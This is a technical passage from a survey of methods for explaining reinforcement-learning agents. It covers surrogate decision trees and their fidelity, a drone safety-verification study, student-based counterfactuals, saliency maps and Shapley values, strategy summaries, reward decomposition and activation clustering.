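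Real data are seldom this tidy. If the lamp had failed to light for 10 of the 300 nearby obstacles, the distance tree's fidelity would be 99% and the lamp tree's would be 100%. The data would then contain evidence against the distance tree. But someone who had built that tree without the lamp as a feature would see only the 99% fidelity and would probably be satisfied, even though the robot drove toward an obstacle in all ten cases where the tree disagreed with it.

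### A surrogate that corrects the agent's mistakes

In *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, Bewley takes an argument that Zhou made in 2004 about extracting rules from neural networks and applies it to agents. Researchers at the time judged such rules by both their fidelity to the network and their accuracy on the task. Zhou showed that these aims conflict unless the network is a perfect and unique solution to the task.

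Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 examples correctly. A surrogate that copies all its answers has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 95%. A surrogate that gets every example right has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 95%. No surrogate can reach 100% on both, because matching the network on its 50 errors means getting those examples wrong.

Zhou concluded that researchers should optimise accuracy if they want to replace the network or fidelity if they want to understand it, but not both. Bewley agrees, and adds that if the goal is to understand the network, a surrogate that generalises better is "an actively bad result", because it can hide the network's limitations.

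With agents, the conflict is worse, because a state seldom has one correct action and very different policies can earn the same return. In an earlier study of simulated driving by Bewley and two colleagues, the largest trees agreed with the original policies in more than 99.9% of test states, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley also notes that the soft decision tree of Coppens and colleagues levelled off at about 30% less reward than the Mario agent it copied. Coppens and colleagues had trained the tree to match the agent's actions, so its reward is a poor measure of how well it explains the agent.

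A small surrogate is especially likely to hide the agent's errors. If an agent brakes for no reason in 5 of 1,000 states, a tree with only four leaves will probably use them to separate larger groups of states, and the explanation will leave out the five errors. Choosing the tree with the highest return, as VIPER does, makes this more likely when the errors lower the return. A person who reads the tree to find the agent's faults will then miss the most serious ones.

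Bewley considers a stricter test that compares how often the agent and the surrogate encounter each combination of state and action. He says that a surrogate with a perfect score would be identical to the agent, but this is true only for the states the agent visits. While the lamp works, the lamp-reading agent and the distance tree go through the same states and take the same actions, so the tree would pass this test too.

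### Must an imperfect copy be wrong somewhere?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build readable models because trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices. The usual argument for this position is that a readable copy would make the black box unnecessary if it matched in every case. Otherwise, the copy is wrong somewhere, and a user can't tell where from the copy alone.

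A tree gives an action for every state, so a tree with 98% fidelity is wrong about the agent's action in one state out of 50. Users can often detect these errors when they want to explain something the agent has already done. If they want to know why a robot braked, they can check whether the tree also gives braking as the action for that state, and discard the explanation if it doesn't. They can't check a prediction this way, because the agent hasn't acted yet.

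An imperfect tree can still support true statements about the agent. "The agent brakes when an obstacle is within 5 metres" may be false, while "the agent braked in 97% of the recorded states with an obstacle within 5 metres" is true. A surrogate reported with its errors can be an accurate summary if the reader knows which states the figures come from.

In another respect, the dilemma understates the problem with surrogates, because it suggests that a copy that always predicts the agent's action has no faults. The distance tree matched the agent's action in all 1,000 recorded states but still gave the wrong reason for the agent's choices. The first half of the dilemma is also incomplete, because a copy that matches the agent in all recorded states might fail in new ones, and a copy that matches everywhere might be too large to read.

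### Deploying the surrogate

The most complete reply is to let the surrogate control the system, so that explaining the surrogate explains the actual controller. Bewley regards this as a legitimate aim in its own right. The network is used to train the surrogate, and its owner can discard it once the surrogate performs well enough. In the warehouse, the distance tree would be the better controller because it would brake even if the lamp were broken.

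According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin has proposed that nobody be allowed to use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no readable model has similar accuracy. This rule would probably keep black boxes out of such decisions almost entirely, because proving that no such readable model exists is much harder than trying a few and failing.

Deploying the surrogate in place of the agent can reduce performance. On the bipedal walker, for example, the critic-driven surrogate earned only 72% of the agent's return. Replacing the agent also doesn't explain its past actions. If a robot has already hit somebody, an investigator needs to know how the original network chose its actions, and a new controller can't provide that.

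### Asking only about behaviour

Many useful questions are about the agent's behaviour rather than its mechanism. A warehouse manager may only want to know when the robot will brake, so that people can keep clear. The distance tree predicts this correctly as long as the lamp works. Bewley suggests treating the surrogate as an instrument for studying the agent, with its uncertainties clearly marked, and never judging it by how well it would perform as a controller.

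This reply is sound, but practitioners often want to know more. One practitioner interviewed by Wu and colleagues described a self-driving car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses the road. The driver needs to know whether the car has calculated that a collision is impossible or has ignored the pedestrian. Both would produce the same action, but only the first is safe. Another practitioner described a car that kept colliding with others in roundabouts. The explanations indicated that it treated a roundabout as an intersection and was searching for traffic lights, so the developers built a separate module for roundabouts. A tree that described only when the collisions happened would have helped less in choosing that repair.

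We also can't safely use a surrogate to answer questions about the agent's behaviour when conditions change. For example, if the lamp might fail overnight, whether the agent will brake for a person tomorrow depends on the mechanism that makes it brake.

### Changing the inputs and testing rare states

A tester who can query the agent doesn't have to rely on recorded states. Write $s[x_j \leftarrow v]$ for state $s$ with feature $j$ changed to $v$ and everything else left alone. Fidelity under this intervention is

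$$F_{\text{int}} = \Pr_{s \sim D,\; v \sim U}\big[\hat\pi(s[x_j \leftarrow v]) = \pi(s[x_j \leftarrow v])\big]$$

where $U$ is the distribution from which the tester draws new values. If the tester sets the lamp to lit or dark with equal probability, half the states stay as they were, and the distance tree's score drops from 100% to 50%. Adding the altered states to the training data also solves the problem in this example, because only a split on the lamp now predicts every action.

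The method gets harder with more features. Nobody can try every combination of values, so a tester has to guess which features might stand in for each other. Some combinations are also impossible, such as a game character standing inside a wall, and the tester may learn little about how a network handles real inputs from what it does with impossible ones.

Testers can also report fidelity separately for important states, as Bewley suggests. When the lamp fails in 10 of 1,000 states, the distance tree's overall fidelity is 99%, but its fidelity in those ten is zero. Collecting enough rare states is difficult, however. If a tester draws 300 of them independently and finds no disagreement, the true disagreement rate in such states is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If they come up once in 1,000 steps, collecting 300 takes about 300,000 steps of ordinary operation, unless a simulator can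 create them directly.

These tests greatly strengthen any claim about how the agent would respond to new inputs. They can't distinguish between mechanisms that choose the same action in every state, such as the cart-pole formula and the lookup table. This limitation matters to someone who plans to retrain the agent, but hardly matters to someone who only operates it.

### Keeping the surrogate local

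A surrogate that has to copy the agent only around one state can be much simpler and more accurate, which is the idea behind LIME. This reduces the errors that come from forcing a complicated policy into a small model, but it doesn't automatically show whether the agent is responding to the lamp or the distance. If the explainer fits the local model to recorded states with similar distances, the lamp and the distance still change together, and the model can attribute the agent's action to the wrong one. If the explainer instead switches only the lamp and queries the agent, the surrogate will identify the right one, however local it is.

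### A safety proof for drones

Bewley doubts that safety proofs for VIPER's trees say much about the original networks, because the trees learned from states in their own episodes, which may differ from those the networks encounter. The drone study by Farooq and Iqbal is a good test of how much of a proof carries over. Each team had to capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid within 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal wanted guarantees that the drones would rarely collide, but considered it intractable to verify the neural networks directly. They did the following:

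1. They fitted a decision tree to each drone's choices. Fidelity was 97.9% for teams of five and 96.8% for teams of seven.
2. They turned the trees into a Markov chain in which a drone usually takes the tree's action but sometimes takes a random one, with probabilities based on how often the tree was right in held-out data.
3. To keep the calculation manageable, they checked collisions for two drones at a time. They modelled the other drones as random processes, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 further episodes.
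4. PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in such models, checked 18 properties. For collisions, they added up the probabilities for all pairs of drones.

The model of the five-drone team satisfied 16 of the 18 properties, including all five about safety. The collision probability was 0.3% per episode, below the limit of 1%. The two properties it failed were capturing all the targets in time and dividing up roles among the drones.

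PRISM's results hold for the Markov chain but not strictly for the trees, because the chain includes random actions and only estimates how the other drones behave. Farooq and Iqbal say that they verify an abstraction rather than the networks, and that they don't claim their figures are upper limits.

They do give a formula for transferring a result to the network. As long as the tree and the network choose the same actions, their episodes are the same, so the network can have an extra collision only if they disagree at some step. With $\hat p$ as the verified probability, $\varepsilon$ as the disagreement rate and $H$ as the number of steps, the network's probability is

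$$p_\theta \le \hat p + H\varepsilon$$

For this study, the right-hand side is $0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2$. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The trees disagreed with the networks about once in 48 steps. To guarantee a collision probability below 1%, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.000035, or about one disagreement in 28,600 steps.

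Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks themselves in 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results with the model's.

| Property | Requirement | Model based on trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Any boundary violation | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum distance kept throughout | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
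| All targets captured in time | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The networks did slightly better than the model on all six properties. This is good evidence that drones controlled by the networks seldom collide under the simulated conditions, but it comes from running the networks, which doesn't require a tree. The comparison includes three of the five safety properties. All the results also depend on the assumption that the drones start in random positions, so they don't cover a team that starts bunched together.

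Farooq and Iqbal attribute the close match on safety to the fact that only 7% of the disagreements occurred in states where two drones were within two cells of each other. But that figure doesn't show that fidelity was high in those states. If they made up 20% of all states, the trees would disagree with the networks in about 0.7% of them. If they made up 2%, the rate would be about 7%, more than three times the average.

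The margin for error is also smaller than the study suggests. For seven drones, the model's collision probability was 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that each of the 21 pairs could add an error of up to 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 in total, and say the result would still be well below 1%. Adding 1.68 to 0.41 gives 2.09%, which is above the limit.

The trees are also questionable as explanations. Farooq and Iqbal present the most common splits as an "interpretable audit trail" of the controller's behaviour, and the most common split of all is on the distance to the nearest target. They calculate this distance from the true positions, but a drone detects targets only within two cells. A network may be able to estimate longer distances from messages and memory, or it may rely on something else that usually varies with distance, as the robot relied on its lamp.

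Some tools avoid this gap for a single agent. They query the network in each state and build the Markov chain from its outputs, so the proof applies to the network directly, without a surrogate tree. Farooq and Iqbal used trees because these tools don't handle teams of agents that communicate.

### Counterfactuals taken from a student

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the situation that would have led to a different action. For example, a car would have moved left if the vehicle ahead had been closer. Such changes are hard to find when the agent sees images, because a search over pixels tends to find meaningless noise that changes the action.

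Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, do the search on a student instead. The student is a small neural network that learns to copy the agent from a list of objects with their positions and, for cars, their velocities. People can't read the student directly, but they can understand changes to its inputs. If $M_S$ is the student, $\sigma$ the original list of objects and $a'$ the desired action, the search looks for a changed list $\tilde\sigma$ that makes this quantity small:

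$$\lambda\,(M_S(\tilde\sigma) - a')^2 + \text{dist}(\sigma, \tilde\sigma)$$

The first term favours changes that produce the desired action, and the second favours small changes. Samadi and colleagues then turn the result back into an image and give it to the agent as input. They count the counterfactual as valid only if the agent switches to the same action as the student.

This last step makes the method much more trustworthy than taking explanations from the student alone. A valid counterfactual is true of the agent, because the agent does choose the other action in the changed scene. Across three driving and game tasks and three kinds of agent, 60.6% to 97.4% of the candidates passed. Without the check, the rest would have been false explanations, though some may have failed because the search hadn't changed the student's action either.

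The pass rates also show that a student's reward is a poor measure of its fidelity. Samadi and colleagues take similar rewards as a sign that the student has learned the agent's policy. On the roundabout task, students of one agent earned 97% to 99% of its reward, but 68% of the candidates were valid. Students of another agent earned 83% to 95% of its reward, and 87% of the candidates were valid. In Pong, one student outscored its teacher, 21.0 to 19.3, so it can't have been playing in exactly the same way.

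Even a valid counterfactual inherits some of the student's errors, because the check doesn't test whether a smaller change would also work. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away. The agent would change lanes at any gap below 20 metres, but the student does so only below 12. The search will suggest a gap of just under 12 metres, and this counterfactual will pass the check because the agent changes lanes there too. The user will conclude that the agent waits until the gap is under 12 metres, though it would have changed lanes at 19. If the agent instead changed lanes only below 8 metres, the same counterfactual would fail. In this example, the check rejects counterfactuals from a student that changes lanes too early, but not from one that changes too late.

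Samadi and colleagues conclude from the counterfactuals that one driving agent changes lanes only when a collision is extremely close, and they suggest adjusting its training to make it plan further ahead. The agent may be reckless, but a student that reacts later than the agent could give the same impression. Testing the agent directly at a series of gaps would show which explanation is right.

The search can also change only the features on the student's list. If that list contains only positions and velocities, the counterfactual can't reveal that the agent responds to the colour of the vehicle ahead. It will give a distance instead, and may well pass the check if distance matters too.

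Samadi and colleagues go one step further and fit a decision tree to the counterfactuals, using the time until a collision with the vehicles to the left, ahead and to the right. Their reason is a good one. An agent's own episodes may contain few states in which it is close to changing its mind, and counterfactuals provide more of them. But the tree learns from a sample that the student helped to choose, so it is another step removed from the agent. They give two of its rules for one agent:

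- Move right if the times are below 7.34 (left), 5.96 (ahead) and 9.64 (right).
- Move left if the times are below 10.48 (left), 4.23 (ahead) and 3.5 (right).

With times of 7, 4 and 3, both rules apply but give opposite actions. The agent would choose only one action in that state, so at least one of the rules, as written, is wrong about the agent.

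## Explaining an agent through its inputs and outputs

Anyone who can query the agent may not need a surrogate. They can change part of the agent's input and measure how its output changes, or use its Q-values to pick out the moments worth watching. Both approaches are distillation in the wider sense used here. Both avoid relying on a copy that behaves differently from the agent, but neither works from a vehicle's log alone.

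### Blurring one patch at a time

The most common explanation of this kind is the saliency map, a picture of how much each part of the input matters to the agent's output. Saulières lists 32 works that use such maps for agents. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make them by perturbation, which means altering the input and observing the effect. Their agents play Atari games, and each has one network that outputs both a score for every action and an estimate of the state's value. The method has five steps:

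1. Take the current frame, scaled down to 80 by 80 pixels, and blur it around one point.
2. Give the agent the blurred frame instead of the original, and leave all earlier frames as they were.
3. Measure how much the agent's output changes.
4. Repeat with points five pixels apart until they cover the frame, which takes about 256 queries.
5. Lay the results over the frame as colours, blue for the action scores and red for the value estimate.

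If $I$ is the original frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

The saliency of the point is then

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2$$

where $u$ is the list of logits, the raw scores that the network turns into action probabilities. Suppose an agent has two actions with logits of 2.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0 and 1.5. The ball's saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$, and the agent now prefers the other action. If blurring a corner of the screen changes only the first logit, to 1.9, the corner's saliency is 0.005.

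Greydanus and colleagues use a blur because it mainly makes the agent less certain where the ball is, whereas a grey square would add new edges. They also compared their maps with gradient-based maps, which show how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Gradients are quick to compute, but they can correspond to changes with no physical meaning in the game.

A patch can have a high saliency score without affecting the agent's choice, because action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If blurring a patch raised both logits by 2, its saliency would be 4, four times the ball's, but the probabilities would stay the same. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities.

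### Stories from maps, and a test with planted pixels

The maps suggested strategies that Greydanus and colleagues hadn't recognised from watching the games. In Pong, the agent often won with a "kill shot" that the computer opponent couldn't return. As the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and little else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this predictable opponent. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good players dig a tunnel so that the ball can bounce behind the wall. The value map lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for 70 frames, which the researchers interpreted as a "tunneling mode". They didn't test either interpretation by changing the game.

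Greydanus and colleagues ran one test in which they knew the right answer. They added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed an expert agent's preferred action, and trained agents to predict the expert's choices. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, note that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps. It is also an easy case, because the added pixels stay in one place and contain the whole answer, while a tunnel is a pattern that a person recognises in many different pixels.

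Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of a control agent and an agent that relied on the planted pixels. The share who picked the control agent as more robust rose from 35.5% without maps to 58.1% with them. All the students watched the videos without maps first, so a second viewing may account for some of the gain, but those who changed their answer generally gave the highlighted dots as the reason.

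### Isolating the chosen action

A patch of the input can matter to the agent without explaining the action it took. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from chess, in which the program Stockfish traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop move. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position worse whatever move follows, so earlier methods mark it as important. One of these methods, object saliency (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*), masks a whole object and measures how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls.

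Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA, first turns Q-values into relative values, so that a change affecting all moves equally cancels out. For the chosen action $\hat a$, state $s$ and altered state $s'$,

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

It then compares the other moves with each other before and after the change. If $D$ is the difference between those two sets of relative values, measured by KL divergence, the score is

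$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

$S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, so it is low if either of them is low. Suppose White has 31 legal moves, the chosen one worth 6 and each of the others worth 1:

| Piece removed | Effect on Q-values | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA's score | Object saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Every move loses 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
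| Knight | The chosen move falls to 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 | 5 |
| Pawn | One other move rises to 7 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |

SARFA highlights the knight but not the queen, as intended. It also gives the pawn a fairly low score, because Puri and colleagues consider a piece irrelevant if removing it only makes other moves more attractive. But whether the pawn is relevant depends on the question. Without it, the agent would have played the move worth 7, so someone who asks why the agent didn't play that move needs to know about the pawn.

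To test the maps, Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles each, either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Object saliency | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

The paper's text describes object saliency as marginally better than no map, but these figures show players doing far worse with it. SARFA's maps clearly helped the players, but the test measures how well a map works as a hint, not how well it explains the agent. Stockfish is a very strong player, so the pieces behind its move are usually the ones that solve the puzzle. A faithful map of a weak agent would highlight the wrong pieces and make players do worse.

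### Shapley values and the warning lamp

SARFA and the blur method change one feature at a time, so they can miss features that back each other up. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by considering every combination of known and unknown features. Let $v(C)$ be the average probability of the agent's action when only the features in $C$ are known. With two features, the credit for the first is

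$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

Feature 1's credit is the average of what it adds when feature 2 is unknown and what it adds when feature 2 is already known. The credits for all features add up to the difference between knowing every feature and knowing none.

The warehouse robot uses only its warning lamp to decide whether to brake. In one state, the lamp is lit, an obstacle is near and the robot brakes. It braked in 300 of the 1,000 recorded states, so $v(\varnothing) = 0.3$. Knowing that the lamp is lit raises the probability of braking to 1, whether or not the distance is also known.

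The value of knowing only the distance depends on how the explainer fills in the missing lamp. *On-manifold* Shapley values, the kind that *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) adapts to agents, use only realistic combinations. In the recorded states, the lamp is always lit when an obstacle is near, so $v(\{\text{distance}\}) = 1$ and each feature gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.35$$

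The distance reading gets half the credit even though the robot ignores it. If the explainer instead draws the lamp's state independently of the distance, the lamp is lit 30% of the time, so $v(\{\text{distance}\})$ is 0.3. The lamp then gets 0.7 and the distance gets 0, which is correct.

A second robot, which brakes if either the lamp is lit or an obstacle is near, shows what each method can distinguish:

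| Method | Robot that uses only the lamp | Robot that uses either |
|---|---|---|
| Change one feature at a time | Only the lamp matters | Neither matters |
| On-manifold Shapley values | Lamp 0.35, distance 0.35 | Lamp 0.35, distance 0.35 |
| Shapley values with independent draws | Lamp 0.70, distance 0 | Lamp 0.245, distance 0.245 |

On-manifold values are the same for both robots, because the robots behave identically in realistic states. Independent draws can produce different values for the two, but only because they include states that never occur while the lamp works.

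The explainer also has to choose which output to divide among the features. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* finds that applying Shapley values to a value function does not explain how the agent behaves or performs, and that applying them to the policy explains its decisions but not its performance. A feature can change the value of every action without changing which action is best, as with the cart's position in cart-pole. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore treats behaviour, outcomes and predictions as separate things to explain. For outcomes, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the difference in expected return between knowing all the features and knowing none, and divides it among the features. The amount of computation an exact calculation needs doubles with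 each added feature, because it covers every combination of features, and 20 features already have over a million combinations.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Claims about an agent's strategy based on saliency maps go well beyond what the maps measure. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. In all 46, salient areas were taken to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they were also used to explain its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

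Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own. They used Toybox, a set of Atari games in which researchers can change the game's state directly, for instance by moving a wall of bricks. The altered screens therefore still follow the game's drawing rules, unlike blurred ones. They trained one type of agent on two games and made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps.

The first hypothesis was that a Breakout agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and aims at it, in which case the highlighted area should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Also moving the ball and paddle didn't restore the original pattern, and neither did mirroring the whole layout. They concluded that the original highlight depended heavily on location. This is good evidence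 that the agent has no general concept of tunnels, but it may still aim at a tunnel in its usual place. The experiment measured only saliency. Counting how often the agent sent the ball toward the moved tunnel would have been a more direct test.

The second hypothesis concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues tested whether the agent used the score to guide its route. They changed the display in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, and making it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed.

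They take this as a failure of the maps, and it is one in the sense that saliency didn't show how much harm each change would do. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in object saliency were only 0.04 to 0.27. All but one are insignificant according to the paper's text, but three of the four are significant in its appendix. But the maps correctly indicated that the agent was sensitive to the score, since its play suffered when the score changed.

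The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent watches for them. Object saliency showed no consistent relationship with distance in 1,000 frames of play. In perturbation maps, closer enemies were somewhat more salient, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies, so anyone relying on recorded play could easily have believed the hypothesis. But when the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the relationship remained significant for only one of the five, and it was weak.

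### What access to the agent guarantees

A perturbation score measures how much the agent's output changes when a patch of a frame is blurred. It is measured on the agent itself, so an inaccurate surrogate can't distort it. But the score holds only for the altered input that the explainer tried. Blurred frames never occur in the game, and Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's response to such images may not be well defined. The score also describes a set of pixels, while people want explanations in terms of tunnels, enemies or aims. Access to the agent doesn't show that it groups pixels into the same concepts as a person.

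The best reply to these criticisms is to use the maps to suggest hypotheses and test them by intervention, as Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend. Their survey describes a test by Annasamy and Sycara, whose object saliency maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions. Annasamy and Sycara placed an extra pellet right beside a path the agent knew from training, and the agent carried on without eating it. This result supports their hypothesis much better than the map did. Maps can also suggest where to look for a fault in the training. When Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their Ms. Pac-Man agents weren't tracking the ghosts, they checked the rewards and found that the agents lost no reward when a ghost caught them.

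Researchers have recently tried to make saliency analysis more systematic. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how the focus of an agent's saliency maps shifts during training, instead of interpreting individual pictures. Maier and colleagues address the lack of known answers against which to check explanations. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software that supports gradient-based explanation methods, and their versions reproduce the memory and screen exactly in 64 games. A researcher can use such a method to identify which part of the machine produced a given pixel, then check the result against the machine's known workings. So far, they have demonstrated this only qualitatively, on the path from joystick to screen. A method that failed on the console would be hard to trust anywhere else, but success there wouldn't validate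 its map of a trained agent, because the agent's network is a separate system whose workings remain unknown.

### Choosing which moments to show

A saliency map explains one frame, and a person can't watch every frame an agent plays. A strategy summary shows short clips of the agent in selected states. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, describe and extend, selects critical states, in which a wrong action would cost the most. It measures the importance of a state by the spread of its Q-values:

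$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

VIPER's weight is the same quantity if the agent always takes its best action. HIGHLIGHTS uses it as follows:

1. Let the agent play, and calculate $I(s)$ at every step.
2. Keep a fixed number of states with the highest importance, and replace the lowest whenever a more important one comes up.
3. Save the steps just before and after each of these states as a clip.

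The most important states are often nearly alike, such as five close escapes from the same ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever is more important. In two earlier experiments with 88 people in total, participants picked the better of two agents more often with either version than with clips of randomly selected states.

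Huber and colleagues had to change the formula for an Atari agent with nine actions. Some of these actions overlap, and the agent rarely tried others, so the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary. They used the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values instead. But if "left" and "up-left" both escape a ghost and are worth 10, while every other action is worth 0, the gap is zero and the summary may leave out a critical moment.

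Both formulas also rely on the agent's own estimates. If the warehouse robot's lamp fails, the robot may estimate little difference between braking and driving on, so the summary could omit the moment before a collision. Gajcin and Dusparic note that summaries suit visual tasks but not others, such as those of a personal assistant. According to *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023), earlier summary methods also need a discrete set of actions, which rules out many robots.

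### Splitting a Q-value by source of reward

Q-values can also show what the agent expects to gain or lose from an action. In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each source of reward $c$ and chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose a Pac-Man agent expects to gain 30 points from pellets if it goes left and 40 if it goes right, but also expects to lose 5 points to ghosts on the left and 50 on the right. The totals are 25 and −10, so it goes left. The explanation is that going right would bring in more pellets, but the agent expects to lose far more points to ghosts there. A saliency map might highlight the ghosts in this state, but it wouldn't show whether the agent was avoiding or chasing them.

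These numbers directly determine the action. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes this as an advantage over saliency maps and combines the method with HIGHLIGHTS. But the separate Q-values usually have to be part of the agent from the start of training. An ordinary DQN outputs only the totals, and nobody can recover 30 and −5 from a total of 25. A researcher could watch a finished agent and learn to predict each kind of reward separately, but the agent wouldn't have used those predictions to choose its actions.

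According to Huber and colleagues, a user study by Anderson and colleagues found that reward decomposition significantly improved people's understanding of an agent, whether used alone or with saliency maps. The effect of saliency maps alone was marginally significant ($p = 0.086$).

### Clips with and without maps

Huber and colleagues tested whether clips and saliency maps work better together. They trained three Pac-Man agents, one with the game's normal rewards, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for getting caught by a ghost. They recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups, which watched either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or clips of randomly selected states, with or without saliency maps. Each summary had five clips. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the network's output back through its layers to the pixels.

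Participants described each agent's strategy and chose up to three objects that were most important to it. They then watched the agents in pairs and picked the one they would want to play for them, earning a bonus if they chose the agent that scored more points.

| Clips | Maps | Average score for choosing objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random states | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
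| Important states | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important states | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of states mattered more than the maps. Clips of important states significantly improved the object scores, with or without maps. They also significantly improved the choice between agents when there were no maps. Adding maps made no significant difference to any of the scores, though maps may have helped people choose between agents when the clips were random ($p = 0.062$) and describe strategies when the clips showed important states ($p = 0.088$).

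Huber and colleagues concede that nobody knows the true reasoning of these agents, so they wrote the answer key themselves. They gave a point for naming Pac-Man, on the grounds that all three agents relied on his position. This should have favoured the groups with maps, since the maps mostly highlighted the area around him, but those groups' object scores were no better than the others'.

Part of the problem was that people didn't know how to read the maps. Most didn't mention them when they justified their answers. In pilot studies, some thought that an agent whose attention was spread across the screen must be good because it considered more information, when it hadn't yet learned what was important. The maps also changed little from one possible action to another. Different maps might have worked better, particularly ones that isolate the chosen action, as SARFA's do. Huber and colleagues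 plan to show people the clips first and add a map only on request, with a written explanation of what it means.

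## Explaining an agent through its internal parts

Researchers with access to an agent's network can record its activations, the outputs of its hidden units, while the agent plays. They use these recordings to group similar states, to trace an output back to the pixels that contributed to it, and to train probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in the activations. They can also change an activation and see whether the agent behaves differently. Only this last method tests whether the agent uses what the researchers have found.

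### Grouping states by their activations

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in an extended version of *Graying the black box*, describe how to build a SAMDP, the simplified model of an agent's movements mentioned earlier. They applied it to DQNs that play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman:

1. Run the agent, and record the 512 activations of the last hidden layer and the value estimate for each of 120,000 game states.
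2. Reduce the activations to two coordinates with t-SNE, an algorithm that puts states with similar activations close together on a flat map.
3. Group the states by these coordinates and the value estimate.
4. Treat each group as a single state, and each passage from one group to another as a "skill". Calculate how long each skill takes on average, what reward it brings, and how often the agent uses it.
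5. Repeat with different settings, and choose between the resulting models by four criteria, such as how well each one reproduces the DQN's value estimates.

The result is a diagram of 15 to 25 groups with arrows between them. Successive states usually belong together, so step 3 compares both a state and its neighbours in the episode with the centre of each group. Suppose there is only one coordinate, group A is centred on 0 and group B on 1, and three successive states are at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The middle state is closer to A, but the squared distances for all three states add up to 1.61 for A and 0.41 for B, so the middle state goes into B.

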